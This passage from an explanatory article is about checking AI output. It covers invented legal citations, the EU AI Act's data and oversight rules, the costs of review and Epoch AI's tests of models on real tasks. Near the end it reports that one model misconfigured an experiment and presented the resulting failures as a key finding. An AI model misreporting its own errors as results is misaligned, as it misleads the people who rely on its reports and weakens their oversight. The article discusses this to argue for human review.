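The first two figures come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). The last comes from the company Vaquill (2026), which also reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases were in the United States. The database grew by nearly three cases a day between the first two dates and by about five a day between the last two.

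Better detection could explain some of this growth. eDiscovery Today doubts that it explains much, because a better search should also have turned up many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But judges and opposing lawyers may also have started checking citations more often, which would raise the number of new cases without affecting old ones. The count also can't be used to work out what share of court filings contain invented citations, since Charlotin does not count filings without them and nobody knows how many the courts have missed. Some of the parties had no lawyer, so not every case is a failure of professional review.

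A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists in a few minutes using a legal database, while an invented citation can lead to a fine and damage the client's case. Checking is therefore worthwhile even if invented citations are rare. Lawyers who skip the check may assume that citations that look right are almost never wrong. Others may read the whole document carefully and still miss an invented case, because it can have a plausible name, court and date. The person who signs a document is responsible for it but may not have opened the sources.

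### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for data and human oversight in AI systems it classes as high-risk. Software that filters job applications is normally in this class, although a tool that orders gloves is not. A clinic in the EU that uses its agent to sort applicants would therefore have to take these rules into account.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for collecting and preparing training and test data. They must look for biases that could affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to correct them. They must also identify gaps in the data. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's purpose. Developers must also consider where and in what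 setting people will use the system. For example, data from job applications in Germany may be a poor basis for a hiring tool sold in Portugal.

A firm that builds a hiring tool on another company's language model usually can't inspect the pretraining text. It can examine the data it adds and test the finished tool's decisions, but it may not be able to tell which gaps in the pretraining text caused a problem.

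Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

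Knowing that AI makes errors may not be enough to catch them. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about AI and how to evaluate its output, and the planted errors still lowered their scores considerably. Employers who want effective oversight should therefore train their reviewers and also measure how many errors they catch.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies both articles to hiring tools from 2 August 2026 and to high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Employers should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies.

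### The case for less review

Review slows work down. If the receptionist is away on Thursday, an order waiting for her approval will miss the Friday delivery, even though nothing was wrong with it. At five minutes per claim, checking a memo with 40 claims takes more than three hours, so a lawyer might write the memo faster without the agent.

People also make mistakes when they do the work themselves. Suppose the receptionist makes a serious error in 4% of the orders she places by hand, and the agent makes one in 1.5%. If she catches 60% of the agent's errors, her review isn't worth 5 dollars, because it breaks even only when the agent's error rate is 1.7%. Going back to ordering by hand would still be a mistake, because it would produce more errors and take more time.

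A program can do some checks better than a person, such as confirming that an order's total is under 400 dollars, that the product code exists and that the order is not a duplicate. It checks the thousandth order as thoroughly as the first. If the program costs one cent per order and catches only 20% of errors, it pays for itself once the agent makes a serious error in more than 0.01% of orders. But it catches only the errors that someone thought to write a rule for. It can confirm that a cited case exists far more easily than it can determine whether the case supports the argument.

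Automatic checks can also change the reviewer's job. If a program removes the obvious errors, the receptionist sees fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones are harder to spot. She may then catch a smaller share of the mistakes she sees, even though she and the program together catch more than either would alone. The clinic should therefore measure that share again after it adds the program.

### How much of an agent's work still needs checking?

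In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies progress in AI, tested how much of its own work current models could take over (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

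*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it. Such work can still be useful, but someone has to find and correct each mistake.

A score of 65% therefore does not mean that the models saved 65% of an employee's time. Suppose a task takes an employee four hours. If checking the agent's version takes one hour and correcting it takes an hour and a half, the employee saves an hour and a half. If the corrections take three and a half hours, the employee loses half an hour. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met mainly the easier requirements, which would leave the slowest part of the work to the employee.

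Some of the mistakes were hard to see in the finished work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The result would have seemed plausible to someone who read only the conclusion. To catch the error, a reviewer had to look at the failed runs and know what might cause such failures.

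Newer models still need such checks. In November, Hong tested six models on Epoch's tasks, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the standard for employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Mollick, who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its public release, considers it close to the level of human experts on most intellectual work at a computer (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He writes that its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. They may also be harder to check, because a receptionist can look up a price but may not notice a poor judgement about which supplier will still be reliable next year.

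Epoch's tasks come from a single organisation and mostly involve research and design, so the results are weak evidence about routine work such as ordering supplies. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Epoch dropped one basic task, making a simple chart, from the test because it had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. An employee can see at a glance whether most such charts are usable, so the remaining failures take little time to catch.
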